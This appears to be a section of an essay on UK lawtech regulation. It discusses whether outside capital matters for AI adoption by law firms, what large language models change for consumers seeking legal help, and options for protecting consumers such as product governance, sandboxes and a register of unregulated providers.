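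Large firms can pay for technology out of their own profits. Allen & Overy spent about $27 million on developing software in 2018–19, equal to 15% of what the London BigLaw start-ups in the Oxford sample had raised in total. Some projects needed little money. One of Britain's 20 largest law firms built an AI tool with two people, a lawyer and a software engineer. Large firms have more trouble attracting specialists who can never become partners than finding money.

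A small PeopleLaw firm is unlikely to employ a data scientist, so it doesn't need a career path for one. But it has to spread the fixed cost of a new system over far fewer cases than a large firm, which helps to explain why firms serving individuals worried most about capital in the SRA survey.

This also leaves large firms as the main point of disagreement with Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who puts much more weight on ownership rules. Armour, Parnham and Sako describe her as arguing that law firms will need more outside capital as technology does more of the work, and that companies are better placed than partnerships to achieve economies of scale. In a 2014 article, she applied this argument to ordinary people's access to justice. In *Lawtech*, Armour and Sako cite that article to support their own view that a lack of outside finance holds back PeopleLaw more than BigLaw.

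The Oxford interviews are good evidence that existing large partnerships could afford the technology they wanted, but weaker evidence that capital would make no difference. A partnership that never considers building a large technology business will not complain that it lacks the money for one. Hadfield's argument is partly about what such firms fail to attempt, which interviews with their staff are unlikely to reveal.

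### What generative AI changes

The theory assumed that AI was expensive to start using, which favoured firms with capital, technical staff and a great deal of similar work. Large language models need far less preparation, so a partnership can buy access to one and start using it without hiring a data scientist. Allen & Overy, a partnership, gave its lawyers Harvey, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's models, in February 2023.

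The growth in AI use since then suggests that who owns a law firm affects its use of AI less than the price and quality of the tools do. Parnham and colleagues found that around half of the solicitors they surveyed used some form of AI in early 2020. By 2026, around nine in ten UK legal professionals surveyed did. The rules on who may own a law firm in England and Wales did not change over that period, so they cannot explain the increase.

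Ownership may still matter for firms that want to build AI services and sell them to clients. These firms need engineers, money to spend before revenue arrives, and managers who can make quick product decisions. Armour and Sako's case for the company form still applies to them. That case would be stronger with evidence that AI-based law firms with outside owners grow faster, or serve more clients, than similar firms owned by lawyers.

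## How could consumers be protected when technology delivers legal help?

Armour and Sako thought in 2023 that technology had done little for ordinary consumers because a lawyer still had to deal with them. Chatbots have since removed much of that obstacle, and people can now get AI legal help from businesses that no legal regulator oversees. Sako and Parnham's 2021 report for the SRA set out several ways to protect consumers, but most would probably need new legislation to bind these businesses.

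### Why consumers still needed a lawyer

According to *Lawtech*, software for PeopleLaw had to translate a lay person's account of a problem into legal terms and the answer back into plain language. Corporate clients have in-house lawyers who can do this, but individuals usually don't, and may not realise that their problem is a legal one.

Suppose a tenant complains that her landlord won't return her deposit. A lawyer would ask whether the landlord had put the money in an approved protection scheme, because a landlord who didn't may owe her a penalty. The tenant may never have heard of these schemes, so she won't mention them. Many chatbots of the time followed prewritten rules and failed when a question fell outside them.

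Machine learning had not solved the problem either. Armour (2021), in *Technology and PeopleLaw*, a paper he wrote alone for the SRA project, noted that models could predict the results of cases in two leading courts with more than 80% accuracy, but could explain little of the reasoning and did much worse with lay people's writing. He and Sako cited research on 5,842 American complaints about lawyers' misconduct, in which software had far more trouble predicting the outcome from the complainants' own accounts than from judges' summaries of the facts.

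A lawyer therefore had to stay involved, which accounted for most of the cost. One website described in *Lawtech* charged £26.40 for a template agreement for couples living together, or £176.40 with a lawyer's review.

### What large language models have changed

The tenant can describe her problem to a large language model in her own words, answer its questions about the deposit scheme and get a simple explanation of the answer. This largely removes the technical limit that Armour and Sako described. Their point about cost still applies wherever a lawyer has to check the answer.

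Rose (2026) reported in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* that four in ten adults would consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor.

There is much less evidence on whether the answers are good. Richard Orpin, chief executive of the Legal Services Board (LSB), said in its *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that "very little existed" on how these tools were working for consumers. The two studies the LSB published in June 2026 covered standards and public attitudes, so they don't fill this gap. In the survey, 70% of respondents expected AI to make legal services easier to use or reach, and 64% expected it to make them more affordable, but these expectations don't show how well the tools work. The SRA has been investigating lawyers over inaccurate citations, and a lay user is less likely than a lawyer to notice one.

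### Why comparing prices may not help

The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, has encouraged law firms to publish their prices so that customers can shop around. In its December 2020 review, it found that more firms were giving information on price, service and redress, but said that customers needed more information on quality.

Armour and Sako doubted that this approach would do much, because legal advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A client who loses a case can't easily tell whether the lawyer was bad or the case was weak, and the faults in a will may appear only after the client has died. Armour explained that price competition can make matters worse, because buyers who cannot recognise quality won't pay extra for it, which may leave only low-quality suppliers willing to sell. He considered computer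 programs credence goods too, so AI legal help is hard to judge both as legal advice and as software.

Sako and Parnham suggested standard products that would let customers compare like with like. A simple will, for example, could have a minimum set of features that every seller had to include. Being able to compare in this way matters most for things people rarely buy. The LSB was considering a similar idea at the time, based on an earlier proposal for simple financial products.

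Armour and Sako answered in 2023 that legal services remain credence goods "however productized". This seems right, but it doesn't defeat the case for standards. A standard can guarantee what a simple will contains, though not that a simple will suits the customer. A man with a business and children from two marriages needs something more complicated. Price comparison is most useful once somebody else has checked that the products meet a minimum quality and the customer knows which one is suitable.

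AI may also make lawyers' work easier to judge. Hilborne (2026) reported in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* that people were using chatbots to check their lawyers' service. Clients used to have to pay another lawyer for a second opinion. But they can't easily judge a chatbot's opinion either. Rose (2026) reported in *LeO* that the Legal Ombudsman had found AI more likely to discourage unhappy clients from complaining than to encourage them. This saves time when a complaint is weak but does harm when it is sound.

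### Coordination and common standards

Sako and Parnham said they were not making specific recommendations. They offered their options for further consideration, several of which would need action from bodies other than the SRA.

One option was closer coordination among regulators. A firm that sells an online divorce service may have to satisfy a legal regulator, the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Coordination could make the rules clearer and help regulators deal with conflicts between their aims. For instance, strict limits on sharing data protect privacy but can also give an advantage to large companies that already hold a lot of data.

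Armour thought uneven enforcement made this harder. Data protection fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is greater, so a cautious firm may put privacy ahead of access to justice. He regarded access to justice as a constitutional right that regulators should weigh against privacy. He suggested that the legal regulators agree a single set of rules for the sector with the ICO and others, and then supervise it. Helping start-ups one at a time takes a lot of staff, and he doubted it could work for the whole industry.

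Another option was for the British Standards Institution to develop principles for legal technology tools and oversee their accreditation. Small firms could then buy a tool off the shelf with more confidence that it worked. This might be practical even in areas of law too complicated for standard legal products. But the SRA survey suggested that access to a technology expert would increase adoption more than a government accreditation scheme would.

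### A register of unregulated providers

Two reviews in 2020 proposed bringing unregulated businesses into the system. Stephen Mayson, who led an independent review at University College London, wanted a single regulator to register and regulate every legal services provider in the long term. The CMA saw merit in a quicker step, in which the Ministry of Justice would set up a mandatory public register of unregulated providers and require them to offer redress.

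A register would let customers see who was selling the service and give them somewhere to complain. Sako and Parnham acknowledged these merits but worried about keeping the register up to date and deciding who belonged on it, such as whether to include a company that sold wills together with funerals. A register that covered legal technology would also need a way to distinguish it from ordinary digital technology.

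*Lawtech* added that if a few large technology companies came to dominate the market, a register might be necessary but would not be enough. Registration alone would not restrain a dominant company.

### Product governance

Product governance is regulation that requires a firm to run, and show, internal processes for designing, testing and marketing its products safely. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pioneered it in financial services. For a tenants' chatbot, it might require the firm to:

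- decide which disputes the chatbot is suitable for
- test it on questions in tenants' own words
- send unsuitable cases to a human adviser
- look for mistakes after launch and correct them

The regulator would check that the firm did all this, but would not have to write rules about deposits or evictions.

Sako and Parnham thought this would suit fast-changing technology better than traditional regulation. It would also let products reach the public sooner than a system like that for medicines, where the regulator approves each product before sale. The public would probably face more unforeseen harms, so Armour also discussed compensation schemes with a simple way to claim.

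In *Why trust is the key to success in legaltech*, the law firm Shoosmiths was less sure. It accepted that formal regulation might make sense for products with wider effects on society, but asked whether regulation would unnecessarily stifle others. The approach also depends on a capable regulator. Armour noted that scrutiny must be thorough to affect firms' incentives. Otherwise a firm could produce the right paperwork and still sell a bad chatbot.

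### Sandboxes and data governance

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a service under supervision with some rules relaxed. In the FCA's version, a firm gets a limited exemption from licensing or other requirements. A firm that harms consumers can lose the exemption and face penalties.

This is harder to copy in legal services, where many businesses need no licence. LawtechUK, a government-backed programme, ran a sandbox pilot in 2021 that gave start-ups advice and access to regulators. Sako and Parnham considered the pilot closer to an incubator than a true regulatory sandbox. Firms had less reason to build strong safeguards because there were no rules to waive or penalties to fear.

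They also raised the possibility of sandboxes that covered both legal and financial technology, or served both PeopleLaw and BigLaw. Firms could learn from each other, but more regulators would have to work together. Access to public court data might attract firms working on divorce, probate or road accidents, which could otherwise learn only from their own customers' cases.

The report came closest to making a recommendation when it discussed data governance. It suggested requiring every sandbox participant to build a robust process for handling personal data as a condition of entry. The organisers might then publish what participants had learned. This would address the regulatory barrier that firms named most often in the SRA survey. It would also add to the cost of taking part, and Armour pointed out that the costs of data protection fall hardest on organisations with few resources. The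 requirement would not cover firms that never applied to a sandbox.

### What the regulators did next

In its July 2021 response to Sako and Parnham, the SRA said it would explore whether product governance could work in the legal sector. It was unsure about standard legal products, because it had seen no significant demand for them from consumers or technology companies. It also planned a checklist of the standards that legal technology companies should meet.

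The response contains the clearest evidence that the research influenced the regulator. The SRA said it had already used the findings to inform its next proposal to the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government fund for regulators' experiments, including a possible project with the ICO. This shows that the research influenced a funding bid, but not that it changed the rules.

The Legal Services Board's *Ongoing work* dates its statutory guidance on technology to 23 April 2024. According to Legal Futures' *LSB tells regulators they need to promote tech and innovation*, the Board set three outcomes for the frontline regulators: they should enable technology that improves access to legal services, balance its benefits against its risks, and be open to technology providers. The Board suggested sandboxes as one method and asked regulators to consider how firms should tell consumers about their use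 of AI.

Sandboxes were among Sako and Parnham's options, but this overlap does not show that they influenced the guidance, because the LSB had done its own research and consulted at length. The guidance took the opposite position from Armour and Sako on one point, encouraging regulators to promote technology that gives consumers information about price as well as quality and redress.

The LSB published its AI plan for 2026–27 in June 2026. Dino (2026), in *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27*, reported that the plan focused on coordination, clarity and confidence. In it, the LSB also said regulators were short of money and specialist staff, and asked the government for several years of support. That shortage is a serious problem for product governance because someone has to judge whether a firm has tested its AI properly.

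In the same month, the LSB joined the government's AI Growth Lab, where firms can test AI products under supervision. The government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* says that the LSB, the SRA, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the ICO will work together on problems that fall under more than one of them. This plan closely matches the coordination Sako and Parnham described.

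The lab matches their idea of a sandbox less well. It is advisory, and Mortgage Soup's *Legal Services Board joins government AI growth initiative* reports that taking part does not count as approval or authorisation. The regulators will consider whether to change any rules after the tests. An unregulated firm may get useful advice, but it has no licence that regulators could withdraw if it ignores that advice.

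### Unregulated firms that sell AI legal help

As with wills, the customer's protection depends on who sells the service. Someone who gets a wrong answer from an unregulated chatbot must rely mainly on general consumer law. That law requires firms to use reasonable care and skill when they provide a paid service, but Armour thought such general standards needed more detail to guide firms. Courts could add that detail slowly, case by case, or a specialist regulator could write it.

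Even what counts as reserved work is uncertain when software does all the work. In 2020 a judge ruled that the online divorce service amicable had not broken the law by preparing a divorce petition, because the petition was not a reserved document. He added that once AI did the checking, nobody at the firm could be said to have prepared the documents. Armour questioned this, because the 2007 Act treats a company as a person and the law already holds companies to contracts that their computers make. But he accepted that courts might read the Act more narrowly in criminal cases.

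For the Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), the consultancy o-x.ai reviewed 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions. It found almost no standards written specifically for AI legal tools that serve consumers directly. Of the standards it did find, 58% were unenforceable guidance. Protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable users, referring people to specialist help and giving them a way to complain.

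The government has mostly encouraged these businesses. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reported that the government had named four companies as good examples of AI improving access to justice. Three were unregulated: amicable, Valla (an employment service), and Contend, whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. The fourth, Law Fairy, is authorised by the SRA. The Ministry of Justice also confirmed another £3.6 million for LawtechUK until March 2029.

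The Law Society has said that solicitors are accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. That principle protects solicitors' clients but doesn't help people who never hire a solicitor.

The Legal Services Consumer Panel represents consumers within the regulatory system. Its *LSCP Work Programme 2026/27* (2026) calls for a market with consumers "at the heart of regulation" and particularly emphasises vulnerable people. These aims support stronger protection, but they don't settle whether it should come from a register, product governance or something else.

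In the LSB's survey of 1,000 people, 57% favoured mandatory regulation over voluntary standards alone. The LSB describes the sample as representative of England and Wales, but says the respondents came from its Public Panel. It recruited the panel's roughly 13,000 members from people who had used legal services (Legal Services Board, 2026), so the results may be less representative of people who have never managed to get legal help.

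The research also identified five protections that people would not give up: minimum accuracy, consent before the AI does anything important, human oversight, redress, and safety, including the protection of personal data. Legal Futures' *LSB exposes “expectation-reality gap” with legal AI* reported that the researchers saw a conflict between these demands and low prices. Human oversight brings back the cost that Armour and Sako thought might be prohibitive. A firm could reduce that cost by having people check difficult cases and a sample of answers, and product governance could require this kind of process.

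Some firms choose to be regulated. The SRA has authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover debts, and amicable is setting up a regulated law firm. But voluntary regulation is most likely to attract firms that are already careful, and consumers mainly need protection from the others.

Compulsory rules would have to define their scope, a problem that worried Sako and Parnham and that general chatbots have made harder. The Legal Services Board acknowledged in its *Chair's blog* that it has no oversight of Contend, but Contend at least presents itself as a legal service. ChatGPT and Gemini answer legal questions along with questions on other subjects. A register that left them out would miss some of the tools people are most likely to use, but including them would require a legal regulator to supervise companies whose products are mostly used for other things.
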